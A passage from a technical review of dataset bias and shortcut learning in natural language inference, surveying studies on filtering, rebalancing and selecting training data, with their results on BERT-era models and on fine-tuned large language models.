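Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between filters and models. SWAG and HellaSWAG are two adversarially filtered datasets about everyday situations. The first models tested scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, and later models reached 86% and 93%. If researchers respond by filtering with stronger models, they remove subtler correlations each time, until the remaining examples contain no signal. But rising scores alone can't show whether the later models found subtler shortcuts or became better at the task.

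Instead of more balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend three existing ideas:

- **Richer contexts.** Add training examples with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that a model learns both the usual meaning of "amazing" and what can change it.
- **Abstaining or asking.** Let the model decline to answer or ask for more information. RoBERTa-large, trained on film reviews, labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer could equally well be disappointed.
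- **Fewer training examples.** Give a large pretrained model a few dozen examples or none, so that it sees less of the annotators' habits. It may still pick up shortcuts from those few examples or from its pretraining text.

They did not test these ideas against filtering. Adding richer contexts is also similar to what they criticise, because a sarcastic "amazing" in a negative review is a counterexample that makes the word less predictive.

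### Does partial balancing fail?

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but they argue that it can't remove all of them. This leaves open how much removing only some of them helps.

In experiments on artificial data with true-or-false features, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a model can keep substantial weight on a spurious feature even after it has confidently learned the real one. Retraining on more balanced data reduced that weight. *When More is Less* (2023) reports more mixed results for medical data from several hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of which hospital the data came from to predict the diagnosis. Balancing the disease's prevalence across two hospitals made training on both more likely to beat training on one, but in many cases training on one was still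 better.

*When More is Less* cites an explanation from earlier work. Balancing makes the label independent of the hospital overall, but the two can still be related among patients whose data look alike. Similarly, in the four reviews, "very" gives no information about the label overall but determines it among the reviews that contain "good".

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, even found a case in which complete balance was the worst choice. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind BERT, to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They varied how often the shortcut was right in the 16,384 training examples, and counted a run as successful if the model at some point labelled all 2,048 test sequences that contradict the shortcut correctly. Each cell covers 30 runs:

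| Shortcut right in training | Two layers, two attention heads | One layer, one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 43% | 7% |
| 90% | 77% | 0% |

Chou and Hoang argue that when the shortcut is usually right, the larger model learns it quickly. The examples that fit the shortcut then produce almost no error, so the counterexamples dominate the rest of training. At 90%, the training signal from counterexamples was about 9 to 17 times as strong as the signal from the other examples. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

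The result may not carry over to NLI. At 50% the shortcut is useless, so the larger model can't have failed there by relying on it. It apparently didn't learn to add up the numbers, whereas BERT starts with a good deal of knowledge about language. Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs at 90% succeeded at some point, but 15 of them later lost the ability. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that zero correlation is always the best target.

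### Training on the biased examples

If some shortcuts always survive, filtering may only make them harder to study. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, therefore reverse the filtering. They remove counterexamples from the training set and biased examples from the test set, so a model can do well only if it learns more than the shortcuts. They intend this as a test of models and don't recommend collecting biased data.

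They used RoBERTa-base to separate biased examples from counterexamples in three ways:

- **Low confidence.** They compute each example's confidence score, as in dataset cartography, and count the examples with the lowest scores as counterexamples.
- **Partial input.** They do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, which for NLI is the hypothesis.
- **Minority examples.** They sort the training set into ten clusters of examples that the model represents similarly. In each cluster, the examples with the most common label count as biased and the rest as counterexamples. A test example joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour in the training set.

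Ordinary clustering mostly groups examples with the same label, which leaves few minority examples. Reif and Schwartz therefore trained a fresh model to predict the first set of clusters and clustered its representations instead. On a dataset of film reviews, this raised the average minority share from under 5% to 15%.

The clusters determine how many examples are in the minority, and Reif and Schwartz cut the other two training sets to the same size. For MNLI, this leaves 309,873 training pairs, or 79% of the original. The three test sets each contain 2,044 to 2,070 of the 9,815 matched development pairs. Reif and Schwartz also split Adversarial NLI, WANLI and QQP (a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates), keeping 82% to 87% of their training data.

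The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI. The bottom row covers three models, each trained on the biased examples that one method selected and tested on that method's counterexamples. The ordinary score in that row is the average over the three models.

| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Low-confidence counterexamples | Partial-input counterexamples | Minority counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
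| All of MNLI | 90.4 | 59.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Random 79% | 90.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Biased 79% | 88.4 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 50.5 |

Training on biased examples lowered accuracy on the counterexamples by an average of 10.1 points with the low-confidence method, 15.8 with partial input and 31.8 with minority examples, across all four datasets and both models (RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large). Training on a random subset of the same size gave almost the same scores as training on the full dataset, so the missing counterexamples must be the cause. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by only two points, so the ordinary test set would barely reveal the problem.

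The differences between rows mean more than the low scores. The low-confidence test pairs are ones that RoBERTa-base did badly on, and wrong labels are probably common among them. On WANLI, RoBERTa-large gets only 19.7% of such pairs right after training on the full dataset, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The minority method probably causes the largest drop because it removes every exception from each cluster, so the cluster predicts the label perfectly in training.

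Results on HANS, a test set that was not selected using RoBERTa-base, confirm the effect. RoBERTa-large scores 56.5% on the non-entailment half after training on all of MNLI, 2.9% after training without the minority examples, and 55.7% after training on a random subset of the same size. Accuracy on the entailment half is 99.8% in all three cases. The counterexamples in MNLI therefore keep the model from relying almost completely on word overlap, which supports the basic idea behind filtering, that the mix of biased examples and counterexamples matters.

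### Putting counterexamples back

Reif and Schwartz then returned 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the minority examples to the training sets. With 20%, RoBERTa-large recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost on the counterexamples. Adding more helped much less, and even with 70% the model did not match its accuracy when trained on the full dataset.

For MNLI, 20% of the 82,829 removed pairs is about 16,600 pairs, which make up 5% of the resulting training set. If MNLI follows the average pattern, restoring these pairs recovers roughly 11 of the 21 lost points, and recovering the other 10 requires the remaining 66,000 pairs. Each of the first 16,600 pairs would then recover about four times as much, on average, as each of the rest.

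Reif and Schwartz conclude that careful data collection helps but isn't enough, and that researchers also need models that generalise better from biased data. The experiment doesn't quite measure the effect of filtering, though, because it adds counterexamples to a fixed number of biased examples, whereas a filter deletes biased examples and tries to keep the counterexamples.

They also applied two standard remedies to the biased training sets. Self-debiasing first trains a deliberately weak model, on only 2,000 pairs in the case of MNLI, and then gives less weight to examples that this model finds easy. The other remedy was to keep only the third of the data with the most variable predictions, as in dataset cartography. The table gives accuracy on the minority counterexamples, with standard deviations over three runs:

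| Training | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Biased examples | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 31.3 ± 0.4 |
| Biased examples, self-debiasing | 50.7 ± 0.9 | 33.1 ± 1.7 |
| Biased examples, most variable third | 51.4 ± 0.4 | 32.5 ± 1.9 |
| Full dataset | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 73.5 ± 0.3 |

Neither remedy gains as much as two points, while the full dataset is more than 20 points better on MNLI and more than 40 on QQP. Reweighting and filtering can increase the influence of the counterexamples in a dataset, but they can't add new ones, so if a dataset has almost none, someone has to write or generate more.

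### New data with fewer shortcuts

Reif and Schwartz cite two studies as evidence that training on bias-filtered data doesn't necessarily improve generalisation. Both studies changed how crowd workers wrote new examples, rather than filtering an existing dataset.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group earned a bonus for every question that BERT answered wrongly, another earned a bonus for every question that ELECTRA answered wrongly, and the third wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained three models on equally large sets of adversarial and ordinary questions, about 11,300 each in the BERT experiment.

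Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial test sets. On the hardest of these, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. It gave BERT significantly better results on nine of the 12, including six where the lead was more than ten points. One reason may be that workers trying to fool a model write different kinds of questions. Those trying to fool BERT asked more about numbers and less about dates and people.

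In one comparison that resembles filtering, Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the adversarial questions that had fooled BERT, and separately on a random sample of the same size from all the questions by the same writers. The random sample gave better results on all 12 outside datasets, for example 65.4% against 60.0% on SQuAD, and results on the adversarial test sets differed little. Keeping only the questions a model got wrong therefore made the training data worse, as did keeping only the hardest part of MNLI.

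Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tried to reduce known biases in NLI data while workers were still writing it. Three groups wrote hypotheses for magazine sentences from MNLI over five weekly rounds, producing about 15,000 training pairs each. One group worked as MNLI's annotators had. For the other two, linguists analysed each round and then banned the words that most strongly predicted a label. Workers in these two groups could also earn small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis with none of the premise's content words. One of the two groups could also chat with the linguists, which made no measurable difference.

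The linguists reduced the biases. RoBERTa-large, given only the hypothesis, predicted the labels less well on the new data than on the ordinary group's, and word overlap became a slightly weaker clue to the label. Models trained on the new data did better on parts of the non-entailment half of HANS in the last two rounds, although the difference was significant only for models already trained on MNLI. On mismatched MNLI and Adversarial NLI, Parrish and colleagues found little difference between the groups.

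The results on mismatched MNLI and Adversarial NLI are weak evidence against the data being less biased. The usual shortcuts still work on mismatched MNLI, so a model that relies on them less shouldn't be expected to score higher there, and its score could stay the same despite some progress. Adversarial NLI is so hard that small improvements are difficult to detect. Scores did improve on HANS, the test best suited to detecting a change in the use of word overlap.

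Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of adversarial questions, and more rounds can change the result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of NLI hypotheses about ten paragraphs. They compared workers who had no model to fool, workers facing a fixed model and workers facing a model that trained on the new data after every round. The test set was about 1,000 pairs that experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

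For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary hypotheses gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on hypotheses written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary hypotheses. Its training data had more varied wording as well as fewer annotation artifacts, so the gain may not come only from having fewer artifacts. The training and test hypotheses were about the same ten paragraphs, which makes this a narrower test of generalisation than Kaushik and colleagues' 12 datasets.

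### Gains without complete removal

People who filter data can reply that they don't need to remove every correlation to improve a model. Training on Wu and colleagues' Seq-Z data raised accuracy on several challenge sets, even though the data still contains correlations, and Guo and colleagues' rewritten pairs also helped on most datasets from other sources. Reif and Schwartz's own results fit this reply, since putting back only a fifth of the counterexamples undid about half of the damage, even though the training sets were still heavily biased.

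Seq-Z hardly changed accuracy on the stress tests, but a model may rely on other shortcuts that nobody has built a test for.

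## Does refinement still help larger language models?

Most of the evidence for z-filtering comes from BERT-base, a model from 2018. A model with better pretraining may rely less on shortcuts from the start, so training it on a refined dataset would help less. The gains on larger models are indeed smaller, and nobody seems to have tried z-filtering on a current large language model.

### Smaller gains on stronger models

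In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained three stronger models on their refined data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from training on the original data. The SNLI-hard row uses Seq-Z, and the other rows use Z-Aug, which keeps all the original pairs. The BERT-base column shows the same comparison from their main experiments, with development-set scores for MNLI-hard.

| Test set | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
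|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 2.48 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| MNLI-hard matched | 2.56 | 1.40 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| MNLI-hard mismatched | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| HANS | 8.21 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| Adversarial suite, average | 3.1 | 2.26 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Average of the five | 3.8 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 1.13 |

The gain disappears on matched MNLI-hard, where ALBERT scores 86.42% with the original data and 86.40% with the refined data. ALBERT still improves on HANS, from 76.32% to 79.05%. Gains shrink partly because stronger models have fewer errors left to correct. On SNLI-hard, training on the refined data removes 13% of BERT-base's errors, 9% of RoBERTa-large's and 7% of ALBERT's. The reduction falls much more steeply on matched MNLI-hard, from 11% to 2% to zero.

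The lasting gain on HANS is uncertain. RoBERTa-large's scores vary by two to three points between runs, so with five runs on each dataset, a difference of 2.9 points could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues trained ALBERT only once on each dataset.

These models also differ in pretraining and architecture. RoBERTa-base has as many layers as BERT-base but was pretrained on far more text. After training on ordinary MNLI, it scores 71.2% on HANS, against 54.4% for BERT-base, a difference of 17 points that is larger than any gain from the refined data. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has fewer parameters than RoBERTa-large. The results therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of better pretraining, and three models are too few to predict how refinement would affect a model a hundred times larger.

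Wu and colleagues' confidence filter may also limit the gains. It kept only generated pairs that RoBERTa-large classified with high confidence, and a model of similar strength may learn little from such easy examples.

Another possible reason is that stronger models rely on fewer of these surface features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface features, kept those that correlated with a label in MNLI, and edited each one out of sample pairs to test whether a classifier's prediction changed. BERT-base relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa-base on six. Rebalancing the data for these features and retraining raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. In a sentiment task, the classifier used none of the features they found, and correcting for them didn't help.

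But the gain from reducing shortcuts doesn't always shrink with model size. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) left the training data unchanged. They mixed the internal representation of each example that a small model classified correctly with that of a same-label example that the small model got wrong. This raised HANS accuracy from 77.8% to 82.9% for T5-large and from 78.9% to 84.5% for T5-3B, which has about four times as many parameters.

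### Fine-tuning closed models on 10,000 pairs

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI Through Strategic Data Selection*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R, which customers can fine-tune (train further on their own data) only through the provider. Customers choose the training data but can't change the loss or see the model's internal representations. They also pay per example. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs costs about $5, while adding the 593,000 extra pairs in Z-Aug would cost about $300. Stacey and colleagues therefore fixed the training set at 10,000 SNLI pairs and varied which pairs it contained.

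They divided their out-of-distribution test sets by difficulty. The harder group contains those on which fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores below 70%:

- the three rounds of Adversarial NLI;
- WANLI;
- COPA-NLI, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third;
- the part of the INLI dataset in which the premise only implies the hypothesis.

The easier group contains matched and mismatched MNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the science dataset SciTail and the rest of INLI. Neither group includes HANS or SNLI-hard.

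The table compares the closed models with two models from the encoder family, which includes BERT. The last two columns are averages over the test sets in each group.

| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | about 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | about 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
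| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |

On the harder sets, the fine-tuned closed models beat DeBERTa-large by 11 to 17 points with less than 2% of the training data. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoder models are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. Some of the gap comes from the choice of tests, because annotators wrote Adversarial NLI to defeat BERT and RoBERTa, and its three rounds make up half of the harder sets. But GPT-4o-mini also leads DeBERTa-large by 16 points on INLI's implied entailments. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa-large are level.

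Fine-tuning on SNLI raises accuracy on SNLI but lowers it on the harder sets, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. Shortcuts may explain some of this loss. However, the models without fine-tuning were prompted with three worked examples that included step-by-step reasoning, while the fine-tuned ones apparently gave only a label. Losing the reasoning could also lower accuracy on difficult pairs.

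### Selecting harder pairs

Stacey and colleagues used the following procedure to make the training set harder without making it larger:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 random SNLI pairs.
2. Draw another 10,000 pairs as candidates.
3. For each label, pick up to 500 of the most difficult candidates.
4. Put them in place of the same number of random pairs with that label, and fine-tune a new model on the result.

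This method replaces up to 15% of the training set and keeps the labels balanced. Difficulty was measured in several ways. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs for which the fine-tuned model's label probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is greatest when all three labels seem equally likely. This requires the model's probabilities, which were available only for GPT-4o-mini. Another method asks the original model to rate each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10, and a third picks pairs that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Harder pairs were also made by joining three hypotheses written for the same premise. The combined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise, neutral if no part contradicts it but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if all three parts are entailed.

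The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, averaged over five runs:

| Training set | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random pairs | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Uncertain pairs added | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |
| Pairs rated difficult added | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 |
| Misclassified pairs added | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 |
| Joined hypotheses added | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 |

Uncertainty sampling does best, but its gain of 1.45 points on the harder sets isn't statistically significant with five runs. With 20 runs, the gain is significant but smaller, at 0.94 points. Nearly four fifths of that gain comes from COPA-NLI, and the average change on the other five sets is about 0.2 points.

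Wrong labels again limit how much difficult examples help. One of the researchers inspected 50 pairs from each source and disagreed with the label of 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs, 24% of the uncertain ones and 54% of the misclassified ones. This probably explains why adding misclassified pairs doesn't help. Uncertain pairs improved accuracy on the harder sets when they made up 15% of the training set. At 30% or 45%, most of that gain disappeared, although accuracy on the easier sets rose.

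Stacey and colleagues normally chose which pairs to remove at random. When they instead removed the pairs the model was most certain about, it scored 60.68% on the harder sets, slightly below the 61.07% from random removal. So adding difficult pairs mattered more than deleting easy ones. But they removed at most 15% of the data, whereas z-filtering removes 77% of SNLI, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from heavier deletion.

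### Replacing pairs with model-written ones

Stacey and colleagues also replaced up to 15% of the SNLI pairs with pairs written by GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, they prompted it to write short premises and hypotheses on 51 subjects, from farming to legal contracts. The model then labelled each pair eight times, and they kept the pair only if all eight labels agreed.

Including these simple pairs in the training set raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on the easier test sets from 79.6% to 83.3%, with no loss on SNLI. On the harder sets, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Half of the gain comes from SciTail, where fine-tuning on SNLI alone had lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 72.6% and the new pairs brought it back to 81.7%. The 83.3% average is also close to the 83.0% that GPT-4o-mini scores without any fine-tuning. The synthetic pairs therefore seem mainly to prevent the loss of accuracy caused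 by training only on SNLI's photo captions.

Simple synthetic pairs don't necessarily make the model less reliant on shortcuts. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNLI, whose training pairs already cover five genres, the synthetic pairs gave no gain on the easier sets (85.55% with them and 85.60% without). This suggests the gain on SNLI came from more varied subject matter rather than weaker correlations between words and labels.

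More complicated synthetic pairs helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on both the harder and the easier sets. For these pairs, the model wrote four-sentence premises and hypotheses that usually depended on two of those sentences. GPT-4o-mini gained 1.3 points on the harder sets and 2.6 on the easier ones, while Gemini gained 2.8 and 2.2, respectively. Command R, which trained on pairs from GPT-4o-mini, gained 1.3 points on the easier sets but lost 1.2 on the harder ones.

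No training set fully prevents fine-tuning from lowering scores on the harder tests. GPT-4o-mini scores at most 61.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 64.8% without it, and Gemini scores at most 68.7%, compared with 76.9%. If performance on difficult, unfamiliar text matters most, prompting such a model with a few worked examples may work better than fine-tuning it on SNLI.

### How this differs from z-filtering

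Stacey and colleagues selected pairs by difficulty or added new ones. Unlike z-filtering, their methods don't measure the correlation between features and labels, so their results don't show whether removing those correlations would help a large language model.

Using a smaller training set doesn't remove the correlations between words and labels. A random sample of 10,000 SNLI pairs would still contain "sleeping" about 117 times, with about 88% of the occurrences in contradictions. The word's z-statistic would fall from 92.9 to about 12.5, but only because the sample is smaller. Such words would predict the label just as reliably as in the full dataset, though the model would see them less often.

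Z-filtering changes only the data, so it can be used with a closed model. AFLite could also work, using embeddings from an open model. Product of experts, however, requires changing the loss, and dataset cartography needs the model's probabilities after every pass over the data.

### Shortcuts in recent language models

Larger models can still fail on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in a condition called "Prompt". Both score between 91% and 94% on MNLI and about 99% on the entailment half of HANS, but only 42.3% and 43.4% on the non-entailment half. RoBERTa-large, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 56.5% on that half in Reif and Schwartz's experiments. The models were trained differently, so these scores aren't a fair comparison between them, but they show that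 size alone doesn't remove the word-overlap shortcut.

Models can also do surprisingly well on MNLI without fine-tuning when much of the text is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from test pairs and prompted OLMo 3 32B for the labels. The model kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 23% on the first round of Adversarial NLI. It may have used clues in the remaining words or seen MNLI during pretraining, and some pairs can be solved without the nouns. If the model learned the clues or the answers during pretraining, filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove them.

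### A filter for video questions

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) trained large models on filtered data, though they used multiple-choice questions about short videos instead of sentence pairs. One example is whether a hand moves an object left or right. They asked the model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and deleted the question if all three answers were correct. This left 57,000 training questions.

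Qwen2.5-VL-7B still learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. On the filtered test set from the same source, it answered 19.3% of questions correctly without the video before fine-tuning and 49.8% afterwards. With the video, its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. Shin and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models with up to 32 billion parameters, each of which gained at least 20 percentage points without the video.

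The filter probably missed the clues because it used a model that hadn't been trained on the dataset. Such a model can reveal only the clues it can already use, and fine-tuning adds new ones. AFLite trains its classifiers on the dataset, and the hypothesis-only model in z-filtering also learned from SNLI, so both can find clues that a model learns to use only through training. The main comparison is between models before and after fine-tuning, not between filtered and unfiltered data, so it shows that this filter didn't prevent the shortcut, but not whether the filter weakened it.

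Shin and colleagues also tested the model on the Perception Test, a set of questions about other videos. Accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. They take this as evidence that the shortcut displaced some of the model's use of the video. But they had filtered this test set too, removing questions that the original model could answer without the video. With three options per question, guessing should give about 33%, so the original model's 21.3% is artificially low, and most of the rise could be a return to chance.

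### Balanced data and edits at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, used fine-tuning on balanced data as the standard for a method that needs no retraining. Suppose a model has to decide from a biography whether someone is a nurse, and the shortcut is the person's gender. If gender and the description of the job are independent once the occupation is known, the model's log-odds are

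log-odds from the job description + log [p(gender | nurse) / p(gender | not a nurse)]

In balanced data, the second term is zero. If 80% of the nurses in the training data are women but only 20% of the non-nurses are, the term is log 4 for a woman and −log 4 for a man. If the job description leaves the odds of being a nurse even, the predicted probability is then 80% for a woman and 20% for a man. Matton and colleagues use another model to rewrite the biography for each gender, then average the predictions, which gives 50% for both.

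On two text-classification benchmarks and six language models, the best version of this method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. But the shortcut must be known, and it must be possible to change it without affecting the label. Word overlap in NLI doesn't meet the second condition, because changing the overlap usually changes what the sentences mean.

### The missing test

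No published study appears to compare a current large language model fine-tuned on z-filtered data with the same model fine-tuned on unfiltered data. Magomere and colleagues z-filtered pairs written by Llama, but they tested the effect on an encoder model. Two 2026 studies of shortcuts in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava's and *Peel, Don't Whack*, still report results on BERT-base.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 z-filtered SNLI pairs would cost about $5 per run, and so would fine-tuning it on 10,000 random pairs. Testing both models on SNLI-hard and each half of HANS would show whether the filter still changes which clues a model uses.
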